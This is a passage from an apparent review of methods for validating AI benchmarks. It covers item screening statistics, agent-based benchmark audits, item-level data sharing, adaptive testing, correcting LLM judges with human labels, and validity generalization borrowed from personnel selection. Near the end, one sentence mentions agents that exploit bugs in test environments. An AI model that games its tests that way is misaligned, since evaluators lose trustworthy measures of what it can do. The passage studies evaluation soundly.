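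A sound item can also rank as anomalous if the benchmark measures more than one ability. Suppose a mathematics benchmark has 180 algebra items and 20 geometry items, all sound. Items in the same subject correlate at 0.64, and items in different subjects correlate at 0.32. An algebra item's average correlation with the other items is about 0.61, and a geometry item's is about 0.35. No value is negative, but ranking items by lowest average correlation would put all 20 geometry items at the top of the review list. A curator who deleted them without reading them would remove geometry from the benchmark.

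### Precision and recall

The 84% is a *precision*, the share of flagged items that are really faulty. *Recall* is the share of faulty items that the tool flags. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 items are faulty, and a tool flags 50 items with 84% precision. Experts who review those 50 items will find 42 faulty ones, whereas 50 items chosen at random would contain about five. The tool misses the other 58 faulty items, so its recall is 42%. With only 50 flags, recall couldn't exceed 50% even if every flag were correct.

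A precision of 84% is more impressive the rarer faults are. Truong's team found about 30 invalid questions among the first 100 in GSM8K, as scored by HELM. Nearly all of these were scoring errors, such as accepting "\$7" but not "\$7.00". If 300 of 1,000 items were faulty, a random selection would have a precision of 30%, and finding 42 of the faulty items would be a recall of 14%.

Recall is hard to measure because it requires knowing every faulty question. The team came closest to measuring it with GSM8K, where an earlier review had labelled 88 of 997 questions invalid. Ranking by any of the three statistics found these questions faster than simpler methods did, but the rate of discovery soon fell, and each statistic missed some. The team's expert also found 16 invalid questions that the earlier review had missed, so recall based on the 88 would be approximate.

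The results also depend on which models supply the answers. On GSM8K, precision improved when the answers came from more models and more organisations. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Getting answers from that many models is easy for a benchmark on a public leaderboard but expensive for a new one.

To save experts more time, the team asked OpenAI's o1 model to review the first 100 GSM8K questions and explain its verdicts. They report a precision of 98%, but that doesn't fit their count of 30 invalid questions. If o1 flagged all 30, its precision would be 100% if it flagged no sound questions and about 97% if it flagged one. The 98% may instead be the share of all 100 verdicts that were correct.

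### Auditing by AI agents

Screening requires answers from dozens of models and can't explain what is wrong with an item. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), a tool that instead uses AI agents to read each task. One agent downloads the benchmark and writes a script that locates each task's instructions, reference answer, tests and supporting files. A second agent opens these files and compares what the instructions ask for with what the scoring requires.

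The second agent follows a written rubric. It has to imagine giving the instructions, without the tests, to five competent developers. If most of them would produce work that the tests reject, the task is faulty. A task that is clear but very hard is not. The agent reports three kinds of defect:

- **Instruction:** the task is ambiguous, misleading or missing information that a solution needs.
- **Environment:** the software or files provided conflict with what the task requires.
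- **Evaluation:** the tests are too strict, too lenient or aimed at something else, or the reference answer is wrong.

Each report cites the relevant files, suggests a fix and rates the defect as major or minor. A defect is major if the task is nearly impossible to interpret correctly or the tests don't match it. It is minor if a competent developer can work out what is wanted, but some would choose another reasonable interpretation that the tests reject.

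For example, one task in Terminal-Bench 2 asks an agent to run Windows 3.11 in an emulator and let other programs control its keyboard. The tests check for the control connection at a specific file path that the instructions don't mention. In MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, the answer marked correct for one question is that a fresco by Fra Angelico was made for a royal palace, but he painted it for a convent. Human reviewers confirmed both findings.

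The team ran ABA on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks in nine domains. It reported major defects in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The share with major defects ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety.

### How accurate are the audits?

The researchers checked precision by reviewing samples of ABA's findings by hand. They checked recall against faults that others had already identified, including those that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 fixed without seeing ABA's results. A strict match means ABA found the same root cause, or a reviewer fully agreed with its finding. The last column also counts partial matches.

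| Check | Number checked | Strict | With partial matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, major findings on 12 benchmarks | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Precision, minor findings on the same benchmarks | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Precision, major findings on SWE-bench Verified, using records of agents' attempts | 25 | 92% | 96% |
| Recall, faults fixed by Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers | 21 | 67% | 81% |
| Recall, known faults in BixBench (computational biology) | 24 | 63% | 79% |
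| Recall, known faults in ScienceAgentBench (scientific data analysis) | 12 | 83% | 92% |

The maintainers' fixes are the best evidence of recall, because the maintainers had practical reasons to make them. However, under strict matching, ABA missed a third of the faults they fixed, and the fixes don't cover faults the maintainers missed.

The manual review behind the precision figures covered 12 benchmarks, but none from safety or medicine, the domains with the most reported defects. ABA reported major defects in over 40% of tasks in each of these domains, and it flagged 115 of 116 tasks in one safety benchmark, PrefCleanBench. A single fault in shared scoring code could explain this, but so could an agent repeating the same misunderstanding of the benchmark. The overall rate of 25.7% is therefore an estimate of how often ABA reports major defects, and the true rate could be considerably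 different.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified is another check on ABA's recall. Wang and colleagues note that ABA had flagged both of the tasks OpenAI gave as examples. But OpenAI found serious faults in 82 tasks, while ABA reported major defects in only 21 of the benchmark's 500 tasks from the task files alone. Even if all 21 were among OpenAI's 82, acting only on ABA's major findings would have missed at least 61 faulty tasks. ABA also reported minor defects in 36 tasks, which are worth reviewing too. On SWE-bench Pro, ABA flagged 31% of tasks, close to OpenAI's estimate of about 30%, but the two audits may have found different faults.

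ABA can also read records of agents' attempts at a task, which reveal problems such as software that has changed since the task was written. On eight benchmarks, reading these records raised the share of tasks in which ABA found major defects by an average of 8.5 percentage points. Only about half of the major defects found this way had also been rated major when ABA read the task's files alone. The team found that ABA also flagged many tasks that agents had passed, which eases the concern that seeing a failed attempt makes an auditor too quick to blame the task.

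Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2. Removing any set of tasks that models often fail would also raise scores, so the increase alone is not evidence that the flags were right. Rankings changed too, and one system rose eight places on SWE-bench Verified. But the systems in the middle of that leaderboard were only a few points apart, so small score changes could move them several places.

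### Cost and repair

An ABA audit costs about \$0.60 per task, or \$200 to \$400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks. People still have to check the findings. If three reviewers each spend half an hour per task at \$100 an hour, as assumed earlier, reviewing the 57 tasks that ABA flagged in SWE-bench Verified would cost \$8,550, compared with \$75,000 for all 500. Reviewing only the flagged tasks would miss any faults in the other 443.

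*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) presents a similar tool, BenchGuard, and reports that auditing 50 complex tasks with five models costs under \$15. It says that experts must review the findings and that the tool's confidence and severity labels are not calibrated, so a finding labelled 90% certain may not be right 90% of the time. When both tools used Claude Opus 4.6, ABA found 15 of the 24 known faults in BixBench and BenchGuard found 13. With so few faults, this difference is weak evidence that ABA is better.

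Audits are cheap enough to repeat, which matters because a sound task can become faulty after release. For instance, a task that relies on a live website may become harder or impossible when the site changes. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes how agents helped maintain Terminal-Bench 2.0 by identifying defects and proposing repairs for the maintainers to review. In pilot runs, auditing alone did not reliably catch such changes, so the workflow also requires that a known correct solution and the scoring code run reliably within the benchmark's time budget.

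### Does the benchmark suit the use and population?

A sound item can still be a poor choice for a particular group of users. *Uplifting Human Decision Making in AI Evaluation by Automating Benchmark Validity Analysis* (ICML 2026) addresses this problem for benchmarks that people want to use in another country or culture. In its method, an evaluator specifies a benchmark, an intended use and a target population, and language models then judge this combination on six dimensions of validity.

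The framework considers the *ontological*, *instance-level* and *representational* components of a benchmark's inputs and outputs. Roughly, these concern which categories the benchmark contains, whether the individual examples are right, and what form they take. Suppose a Kenyan health service wants to use American medical exam questions to choose an AI assistant for nurses. The six dimensions might then raise these questions:

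| | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Do the questions cover illnesses that the nurses see, such as malaria? | Do the possible answers match decisions that nurses make? |
| Instance-level | Is each case plausible in a Kenyan clinic? | Is each keyed answer right under Kenyan treatment guidelines? |
| Representational | Do the questions resemble what nurses would write, in the languages they use? | Does the scoring accept answers in those languages and in local units? |

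Translating a benchmark into Swahili could improve its representational fit without adding any questions about malaria. The researchers applied the method to 24 combinations of benchmark, use and population in five regions, and found that how people adapt a benchmark affects its validity in systematic ways.

The paper also reports validating the method through studies with human experts, but its abstract doesn't give the rate at which the language models and experts agreed. An evaluator would need that rate for each dimension, because overall agreement could hide differences between dimensions. For example, language models might agree with experts about whether a question is in the right language but disagree about whether an answer fits local values.

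An item from ThaiExam, the Thai benchmark in Truong's study, shows how difficult such judgements can be. A doctor is called to an emergency just as the national anthem begins, when people are expected to stand still. The keyed answer is to run back by a route where nobody will see. Truong's team classed the item as ambiguous because running straight back is morally better, while the key reflects the exam's emphasis on outward conformity. The item may suit an evaluator testing whether a model understands what the exam rewards, but not a hospital testing how a model would respond to an emergency.

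Evaluators who don't want to rely on a model's judgment can use the model to find relevant items instead. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes a tool that searches many benchmarks for items matching a stated use. In the Kenyan example, a search for questions about malaria might return only a few, which would reveal the gap. Human evaluations indicate that the tool retrieves relevant items, but people familiar with the use still have to decide whether those items are enough.

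### Hard cases

The hardest sound items can look anomalous to a statistical screen. If only the best of $M$ models answers an item correctly, and its total score is $z$ standard deviations above the average, the item-total correlation is

$$r=\frac{z}{\sqrt{M-1}}$$

With 80 models and a $z$ of 2, this correlation is about 0.23. The item therefore passes a test that flags only negative correlations, but it may rank below most sound items of medium difficulty. Tetrachoric correlations are even less dependable here. Each depends on whether the best model also solved the other item, and goes to 1 or −1 without a statistical correction. Reviewers should solve such items themselves before removing them, because they may be the only ones that still separate the strongest models.

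Mistakes that models share are harder to detect. If every model makes the same mistake as the answer key, they are all marked correct, and a screen has no variation in scores to analyse. If every model is right and the key is wrong, they all fail, but an evaluator can easily list the items that no model passes. If the strongest models have memorised a wrong key through contamination, the item correlates positively with total scores and looks sound. An auditing agent trained on similar text may also accept the wrong answer.

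Evaluators can estimate how many faults remain undetected by comparing the findings of two tools. Suppose one tool finds 42 faults, another finds 50, and 21 are found by both. The second tool found half of the faults that the first one found, so if the tools work independently, it probably found half of all faults, which implies a total of 100. Together they found 71, leaving 29. But if there are another 20 faults that neither tool can detect, the estimate is still 100 when the true total is 120. A statistical screen and an agent are a better pair than two similar agents because they use different evidence, but neither replaces an expert who solves the item without seeing the answer key.

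An auditor may also come from the same family as a model under test. ABA runs on Claude, as do several systems on the leaderboards that Wang's team recalculated. If the auditor flags as unclear the same instructions that other Claude models misread, removing the flagged tasks would favour those models. The team did not test for this bias.

Its published results give no sign that ABA favoured Claude. Among the top 15 systems on Terminal-Bench 2 after all flagged tasks were removed, the four that use Claude gained 10.7 points on average, and the eight that use OpenAI's models gained 11.4. This is only a rough check, because the sample is small and the systems also differ in their harnesses. A better test would repeat the audit with agents from several developers and compare which tasks each agent flags.

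### Sound items can still measure the wrong thing

ABA's rubric covers whether the scoring matches the instructions, but not whether the instructions make a good test of the construct. A set of arithmetic questions with perfect answer keys could pass the audit even if its creators called it a test of scientific reasoning. The analysis of use and population could show that the questions don't suit a particular job, but it can't establish that scientific reasoning is one construct or that these scores reflect it.

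Statistical screening uses models' scores, but it only compares items with others in the same benchmark. If most of the items depend on memorised text, an item that requires reasoning may look anomalous. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address content validity or the consequences of using the scores.

None of these methods compares scores with real outcomes either. An auditor could confirm that a coding task has clear instructions and fair tests, but would need maintainers' decisions, like those METR collected, to learn how often passing patches are good enough to use.

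## Reusing validity evidence across benchmarks, models and uses

Automated checks reduce the work of gathering evidence about one benchmark. Evaluators can reduce it further by reusing existing evidence, such as other people's records of how models answered each item, or the human labels from an earlier test. Each kind of reuse assumes that the new case resembles the old one in some respect, and the result is only as trustworthy as that assumption.

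### Sharing item-level data

A benchmark run produces *item-level data*, the record of each model's answer and score on every item, but developers usually publish only the average. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (Jiang et al., 2026) argues that evaluators should release the full record by default, along with the items and the test conditions, because the important questions about validity concern individual items. An average can't show whether an item separates strong models from weak ones, whether models are using a shortcut, or whether a higher score comes from greater ability or from contamination.

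To show that such releases are practical, they built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Some datasets have responses from 252 models, but others have responses from only 11, far fewer than the 60 to 80 models that Truong and colleagues recommend for screening items.

One analysis covers 567 items from MMLU, answered by 66 older models, and 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a harder version reviewed by experts, answered by 72 newer models. An item's discrimination is the correlation between models' results on it and their scores on the rest of the test. On about a quarter of the MMLU items, models averaged below 20%, worse than the 25% expected from guessing, and discrimination averaged roughly zero. Strong models did no better than weak ones on these items, on average, so some items may have wrong answer keys or misleading wording. MMLU-Pro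 had fewer items with low discrimination, but the newer models averaged at least 80% on 373 of its items. Because the two groups of models differ, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from the benchmark's design.

Shared data can also reveal that a benchmark measures something unintended. Task 15 of bAbI is a set of short deduction puzzles about which animals fear which. Jiang's team used factor analysis to group the items by which models tended to answer them correctly. If models differed only in their ability to deduce, the groups should have been unrelated to which animal was the answer. But all 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Differences between models therefore partly reflect a tendency to name particular animals. This is a good reason not to use the total score to rank models on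 deduction, although they may still be able to deduce.

One objection to publishing items is that it makes contamination worse. Jiang and colleagues reply that developers need to know the test items to filter them out of their training data, and that published responses help outsiders investigate suspected leaks. Publication does help developers who want to avoid contamination, but it also lets other developers train on the items. Jiang and colleagues also suggest holding back some items, giving access only to verified researchers, or releasing items after an embargo. They acknowledge that nobody has yet established how well these safeguards work.

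A developer could also publish only a table of which models got which items right, without the items' text. That is enough for item response models and the statistical screens described earlier. But readers couldn't have found the problem with bAbI this way, because they would have needed the answers.

NIST's 2026 testing programme offers another way to share evidence without releasing items. It uses sequestered data, which the tester keeps from developers. A tester can then publish results, and potentially statistics about the items. But outsiders have to trust the tester to find mistakes, and many errors in FrontierMath's private problems remained for more than a year.

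Cost is a weaker objection to releasing a model's responses. They already exist when a run ends, so the remaining work is mainly converting, checking and uploading files. Jiang and colleagues distinguish this cost from that of maintaining a common archive, which needs storage, quality control and long-term funding. No single developer has much reason to pay for an archive, although all of them could benefit from it.

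### Shorter tests

Evaluators can also reuse what earlier models' answers reveal about the items. Once many models have answered a benchmark, an analyst can fit the item response model and give a new model only the most informative items. When items differ in discrimination $a_i$, the information that item $i$ provides about a model of ability $\theta$ is

$$I_i(\theta)=a_i^2\,P_i(\theta)\,\bigl(1-P_i(\theta)\bigr)$$

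where $P_i(\theta)$ is the model's chance of answering correctly. An adaptive test starts with a rough guess at the model's ability and picks the item with the most information at that point. It updates the estimate after each answer and stops when the standard error, roughly one divided by the square root of the total information, is small enough.

Suppose the current estimate is $\theta=1$ and three items are available. The last column shows how many items of each kind would reduce the standard error to 0.3.

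| Item | Discrimination | Difficulty | Chance of success | Information | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.25 | 45 |
| B | 2 | 1.5 | 27% | 0.79 | 15 |
| C | 2 | −1.0 | 98% | 0.07 | 158 |

The test picks item B because it discriminates better, even though item A's difficulty exactly matches the model's ability. Adaptive testing therefore reduces the number of items most when a benchmark mixes a few very informative items with many weak ones. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports this pattern on six safety benchmarks, which include direct harmful requests and questions about bioweapons. Adaptive selection cut the number of items by a factor of roughly 100 where discrimination varied widely between items, and by less where items discriminated about equally well.

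A fixed short test is easier to share, because every model answers the same items. *metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) reduced six benchmarks from a total of 28,632 items to 858, using answers from more than 5,000 models on a public leaderboard. It removed items that were too easy or unrelated to the total score, drew many random subsets to find a good set of 350 items per benchmark, and then used an item response model to choose the most informative of those. On models set aside for testing, the short version predicted each benchmark's full score with a typical error of 1.24 percentage points, and the average over all six benchmarks with an error of 0.58 points.

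Random selection also did surprisingly well. With 350 items per benchmark, the best random subset of GSM8K had an error of 1.45 points, compared with 1.42 for the item response model. The difference was larger on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, where the item response model halved the error from 1.68 points to 0.85. An evaluator without data from thousands of models could start with a random sample and lose little accuracy on some benchmarks. But an error of over a point is too large to separate leading models whose scores differ by less.

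These methods reduce the work of measurement, but they do not make any claim more valid. Kipnis and colleagues chose items to reproduce the original scores, so even a short version that did this perfectly would reproduce the effects of any flaws in the full benchmark. The selection can even favour bad items, because an item that only the top-scoring models have memorised appears very informative. Evaluators should therefore check items for faults before shortening a benchmark, then confirm that the selected items still cover the construct.

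Short tests are also riskier for some safety claims than for estimates of ability. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in response to 1% of harmful requests. A test of 20 randomly chosen requests has an 18% chance of detecting at least one such response, while a test of 2,000 is almost certain to. An adaptive test can detect the problem more often if earlier models failed on the same requests, but a new model may have a weakness that no earlier model had.

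That risk is part of a wider one, that items behave differently with new models than with old ones. Jiang and colleagues ran a related test on MMLU-Pro. They estimated item statistics from 122 models, then estimated them again with each developer's models left out in turn. On average, the new estimates correlated with the originals at 0.999 for difficulty and 0.997 for discrimination. High correlations were likely, though, because the samples shared most of their models. Even without Qwen, the developer with the most models, 95 of the 122 remained. A better test would estimate the statistics from older models and check them on newer ones.

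### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

Where experts have to score the answers, labels cost more than running the model. *Prediction-powered inference* lets an evaluator combine a few human labels with many cheap verdicts from an LLM judge. People and the judge both score a small random sample, which shows how far the judge is off on average. The evaluator then subtracts that error from the judge's average on a much larger set. If $j$ is the judge's verdict and $h$ is the human one, the corrected score is

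$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{large set}} j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}}(h-j)$$

Suppose an LLM judge accepts 80% of a model's answers on a set of 10,000. On another 400 answers that people have also labelled, the judge accepts 8% that people reject and rejects 2% that people accept. It is therefore too generous by 6 points on average, and the corrected score is 74%. The variance of this estimate is

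$$\frac{0.80\times0.20}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.10-0.06^2}{400}\approx 0.000257$$

which gives a standard error of 1.6 points. The 400 human labels alone would give a standard error of 2.2 points, and an evaluator would need about 750 of them to match the combined estimate. The judge's verdicts alone would have a standard error of only 0.4 points, but around a score that is 6 points too high.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues set out the general method in *Prediction-powered inference* (2023) and proved that its confidence intervals are valid whatever model supplies the predictions. They tested it on data from several sciences. The method needed 189 human labels to show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, compared with 449 without the predictions. The saving was smaller for gene expression, at 764 labels instead of 900. When they treated the predictions as real measurements, the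 intervals missed the true value in every application.

The guarantee holds only if the labelled answers are a random sample from the same population as the large set, or if the evaluator knows how the two differ and reweights the data. If people label only the answers that were difficult for the judge, the simple correction will be wrong. The method also treats the human labels as correct. If the annotators prefer long answers regardless of quality, the corrected score will include that preference.

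Some evaluators try to avoid human labels by directly removing a known bias, such as an LLM judge's preference for long answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that removing the effect of length made it harder to find the best summaries in SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, because people also gave longer summaries higher scores. The same correction helped on another dataset, LLMBar, where length was unrelated to quality. An evaluator needs some human judgements to know which situation applies.

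### When the judge is no better than the model

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased correction of this kind can save much when the judge is weaker than the model it scores. For right-or-wrong scores and random sampling, the human labels can be worth at most

$$\tau_{\max}=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times their number, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. If the judge agrees with people no more often than the model is right, $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so $\tau_{\max}$ is at most 2. Even an unlimited number of the judge's verdicts can't do more than double the value of the labels.

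High agreement is easy to achieve when a model is nearly always right. If a model gets 92% of its answers right, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with people 92% of the time but provides no information. A judge with only 90% agreement on that model must reject at least as many right answers as wrong ones, so at most half of its rejections are correct. The table compares the judge from the example above with a judge that has the same 90% agreement on a stronger model.

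| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 74% | 92% |
| Judge agrees with people | 90% | 90% |
| Judge too generous | 8% | 5% |
| Judge too harsh | 2% | 5% |
| Share of the judge's rejections that are correct | 90% | 38% |
| Most that each human label can be worth | 2.1 labels | 1.1 labels |

The twofold limit doesn't apply to the weaker model, because the judge agrees with people much more often than that model is right. In the example, the 400 labels are worth about 750, or about 820 if the weight given to the judge is adjusted. For the stronger model, the judge saves at most about 10% of the labels, even though its agreement rate is the same and its errors cancel out on average. A high agreement rate is therefore poor evidence that a judge will reduce the number of labels needed.

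In experiments with 2024 models, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible gain usually fell short of the limit. On MMLU, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it came close to two for some models. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. Newer judges will be more accurate, but the models they score are also better, and the proof concerns how the judge compares with the model it scores.

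Evaluators can save more when judging is easier than doing the task. A judge with a reference solution may recognise a wrong answer to a problem it couldn't solve, and a computer can check a formal proof that took a strong model hours to find. Doubling the value of expert labels can also save a lot of money. But evaluators still need experts, and for the newest models they need roughly as many labels as before.

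The labels from one model also can't safely be reused for the next. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a different approach to correction by building the judge's rates of true and false positives into the estimate. It is tempting to measure these rates once and apply them to later models. In the example, the judge accepts 97% of good answers and 31% of bad ones. If it accepts 85% of a new model's answers, the formula used earlier for maintainers' decisions gives

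$$\frac{0.85-0.31}{0.97-0.31}\approx 0.82$$

This looks like an 8-point improvement over the old model's 74%. But if the new model's mistakes are more convincing and the judge accepts half of them, its true score is also 74%. Dorner's team reasons that a judge's bias can differ greatly between models, so evaluators have to estimate it separately for each one.

An uncorrected judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge scores models on yes-or-no questions by comparing their answers with its own, and every model gets right all the questions that the judge gets right, plus some that the judge gets wrong. Each extra correct answer disagrees with the judge's, so the most accurate model gets the lowest score.

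### Validity generalization in personnel selection

Employers have faced a similar problem with tests for job applicants. Industrial psychologists long believed that they had to validate a test separately for each job and employer, because its correlation with job performance varied so much between studies. In 1977, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that much of this variation came from small samples and other flaws in the studies. If so, an employer could rely on earlier studies instead of running a new one, which Schmidt and Hunter called *validity generalization*.

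Their method compares how much the correlations vary with how much they would vary by chance. When the true correlation is $\rho$ and a study has $n$ workers, the sampling variance of the observed correlation is about

$$\frac{(1-\rho^2)^2}{n-1}$$

Suppose many firms each study 70 workers, and the true correlation is 0.25 everywhere. The observed correlations will have a standard deviation of 0.11, so most will fall between 0.03 and 0.47. A psychologist who sees these results might conclude that the test works well in some firms and not at all in others. If the observed standard deviation is instead 0.13, subtracting the variance expected by chance leaves a standard deviation of about 0.06 in the true correlations. Nearly all of them would lie between 0.12 and 0.38. A new firm that resembles those studied could expect the test to be of some use.

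Psychologists also correct the average correlation for errors that make it too low. One is unreliable performance ratings, which the attenuation formula addresses. Another is *range restriction*. An employer observes the performance only of the people it hired, and if it hired those with high test scores, the scores of its workers vary less than those of applicants. The usual correction is

$$r_c=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1+r^2(u^2-1)}}$$

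where $r$ is the correlation among workers and $u$ is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by that among workers. If $r$ is 0.25, the corrected value is 0.36 when $u$ is 1.5, but only 0.27 when $u$ is 1.1.

Analysts rarely knew $u$ for each study, so they often applied a value from a few studies to all the others. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that this had inflated the results for decades. Many of the studies had tested existing workers whom the employer had not selected with the test, so their scores were hardly restricted. Without the excessive corrections, the estimated correlation between cognitive ability tests and job performance fell from 0.51 to 0.31, and the estimates for many other selection methods fell by 0.10 to 0.20. Oh, Le and Roth disputed this reasoning in 2023, and the right size of the correction remains unsettled. The tests were useful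 under either estimate, but the figure employers had relied on depended heavily on an assumption that few of the original studies had checked.

AI evaluators could easily make the same mistake. A company mostly sees outcomes for the models it deployed, and it probably chose them partly for their benchmark scores, so correcting for range restriction would be reasonable. But an analyst who took the size of the correction from another company that chose its models differently could make a weak benchmark look like a good predictor.

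### Building evidence from components

Validity generalization needs many studies of similar jobs. *Synthetic validity*, a term that Charles Lawshe introduced in the 1950s, is meant for jobs with too few workers to study. The psychologist divides the job into components, such as handling complaints or keeping accounts, and uses evidence from other jobs to estimate how well a test predicts each component. These estimates then combine into a prediction for the new job. If component $k$ has weight $w_k$ and correlates $r_k$ with the test, and components $j$ and $k$ correlate $c_{jk}$ with each other, the test's correlation with overall performance is

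$$r=\frac{\sum_k w_k r_k}{\sqrt{\sum_j\sum_k w_j w_k c_{jk}}}$$

when every component has a variance of 1.

A hypothetical coding benchmark's scores correlate 0.6 with how well models fix bugs, 0.4 with how well they write tests, and 0.1 with how well they explain changes to customers. Performance on any two of these tasks correlates 0.5. For a job in which the three tasks count equally, the benchmark's predicted correlation with overall performance is 0.45. If explaining changes counts four times as much as each of the other tasks, the predicted correlation falls to 0.27. A company could calculate this before deploying a model, without running its own outcome study.

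The calculation assumes that performance is a weighted sum, so strength in one component makes up for weakness in another. This is often wrong for an AI agent working alone. If a task has ten steps and the agent has an independent 95% chance of completing each, it finishes the whole task about 60% of the time. One weak step can make success rare, however good the rest are. Evaluators would need to study complete tasks to learn whether to add the components or multiply them.

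### Would this work for AI?

Nobody appears to have tested validity generalization or synthetic validity on AI benchmarks with real outcomes. In related work, Kearns's model of many subtasks predicted scores on a subtask it had not used, but that outcome was another test score. The field lacks a collection of studies that compare scores on the same benchmark with similar outcomes in different organisations.

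The small number of models makes it hard to tell whether validity generalizes. If the true correlation is 0.5, the observed correlation has a sampling standard deviation of 0.09 in a study of 70 workers and 0.17 in a study of 20 models. METR's comparison of test results with maintainers' decisions had only five models, which would give 0.38. Models are also less independent than workers, so the real figures for models may be higher. With sampling error this large, chance would explain almost any variation between studies, and an analyst might conclude that validity generalizes when the studies were too small to show otherwise.

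The relation between scores and outcomes would also have to stay the same as models change. Next year's job applicants will be much like this year's, but next year's models may have new tools and new training methods. A different harness can change the relation. So can contamination, which is harder to prevent for the many AI benchmarks that are public from the start than for a hiring test, which an employer can keep secure for years.

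Researchers could test some of these conditions now. They might ask maintainers at each of 12 software projects to review 15 patches per model from the same 20 models, then check whether the correlation between benchmark scores and acceptance varies between projects by more than chance. The 3,600 reviews would cost \$180,000 at half an hour each and \$100 an hour. With only 15 patches, a model's acceptance rate at each project would have a standard error of up to 13 percentage points, so the researchers would have to correct for unreliability and show how much their conclusion depends on the correction. They would also need to repeat part of the study with models released after the first round.

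## General validation methods across technologies and lifecycle phases

Evaluators who reuse only the method that produced old evidence, and not the evidence itself, can assume less about how closely the new case resembles the old one. For example, a procedure for finding test cases that leaked into training data could serve a language model this year and a medical image classifier next year, although each would need its own check. Some researchers and standards bodies want general validation methods of this kind, for many technologies and every phase of a system's life. The case for them has four premises:

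1. People who make decisions about AI systems need valid measurements.
2. Validating one instrument at a time can't keep pace with new systems and new instruments.
3. Threats to validity recur in similar form across technologies and phases.
4. Evaluators can reuse methods aimed at those forms.

If all four are true, general methods seem to deserve investment.

People need a valid measurement only when the result could change what they do. If a hospital will run a supervised trial of a diagnostic tool regardless of its benchmark score, it doesn't need to validate the benchmark. But a developer deciding whether to release a model that might help someone make a weapon can't release it first and observe the outcome, so it has to rely on tests.

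The claim about pace is strongest for frontier language models, because thorough validation can take months and models may saturate a benchmark in about a year. It is weaker for technologies that change slowly. An airport that keeps the same face recognition system for years has time to validate it separately. Not every benchmark needs validation, either. A regulator that relied on ten benchmarks could pay for ten thorough validations, but would have to pay for new ones whenever models saturated those benchmarks.

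### The same inferences in different fields

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) provides evidence that threats to validity recur. It adapts Kane's argument-based approach to machine learning. An evaluator defines the inference, specifies conditions that would make it valid, gathers evidence for and against those conditions, and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. Conditions written for one benchmark would be hard to reuse, so the paper breaks each inference into smaller ones that many benchmarks share.

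| Inference | From | To | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | A score on test data | The expected score on new data of the same kind | Test data are independent of the model, randomly sampled and numerous |
| Extrapolation | The expected score on one benchmark | Scores on other relevant benchmarks | Performance holds across related problems and data, and the score is informative about other metrics |
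| Conceptualization | Scores across benchmarks | Performance on the task in general | The problem, data and metric represent the task |
| Predictability | The best score any model achieved | The best score possible | Models are diverse, data are plentiful and someone measured the relevant variables |
| Decision | Performance on the task | A rule for acting on scores | The rule reflects what people value, is fair to different groups and does no wider harm |

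Their first case is ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Reported error rates fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, which computer vision researchers treated as progress on image classification in general. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the dataset in 2019 using the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse but kept their ranking. Kornblith and colleagues found that 16 models also kept nearly the same ranking on other image datasets. This evidence supports extrapolating the models' ranking but not their error rates.

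The scoring rule weakens inferences from these benchmarks to image classification in general. About 20% of ImageNet's images have more than one plausible label, but the answer key allows only one. To compensate, the challenge gave full credit if the right label was among a model's five guesses. A model would get full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer if it guessed "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan". Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is better evidence of which models are improving than of how often they will misclassify other images.

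The same scheme applies to the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 competition in sociology. Researchers used 15 years of survey data on more than 4,200 families to predict outcomes for teenagers, such as school grades. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best of 160 models scored 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for whether someone had been laid off. Concluding from these scores that nobody can predict life outcomes well would also require evidence that the sample was large enough, that the survey recorded the relevant facts, and that the models were diverse enough to find any pattern.

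Epoch AI made a similar inference when it concluded from models' failures that some FrontierMath problems were too hard for them. The inference failed because many of the problems were faulty. None of the conditions in the table explicitly requires a correct answer key, so an evaluator who only worked through the list could make the same mistake. Two cases also can't establish that threats recur everywhere, and both involve predicting a known answer. Agents that exploit bugs in a test environment raise problems that aren't on the list.

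### Claims about designed artefacts

Larsen, Lukyanenko and colleagues (2025), in *Validity in Design Science*, propose a scheme for anything that researchers design, including software, models and methods. They searched about 7,500 sources from fields such as medicine, engineering and law, and found 2,418 candidate types of validity. Their framework sorts the claims that designers make into three kinds:

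- A **criterion claim** is that the artefact is useful compared with some standard, ideally the best existing alternative.
- A **causal claim** is that a particular part of the artefact produces the benefit.
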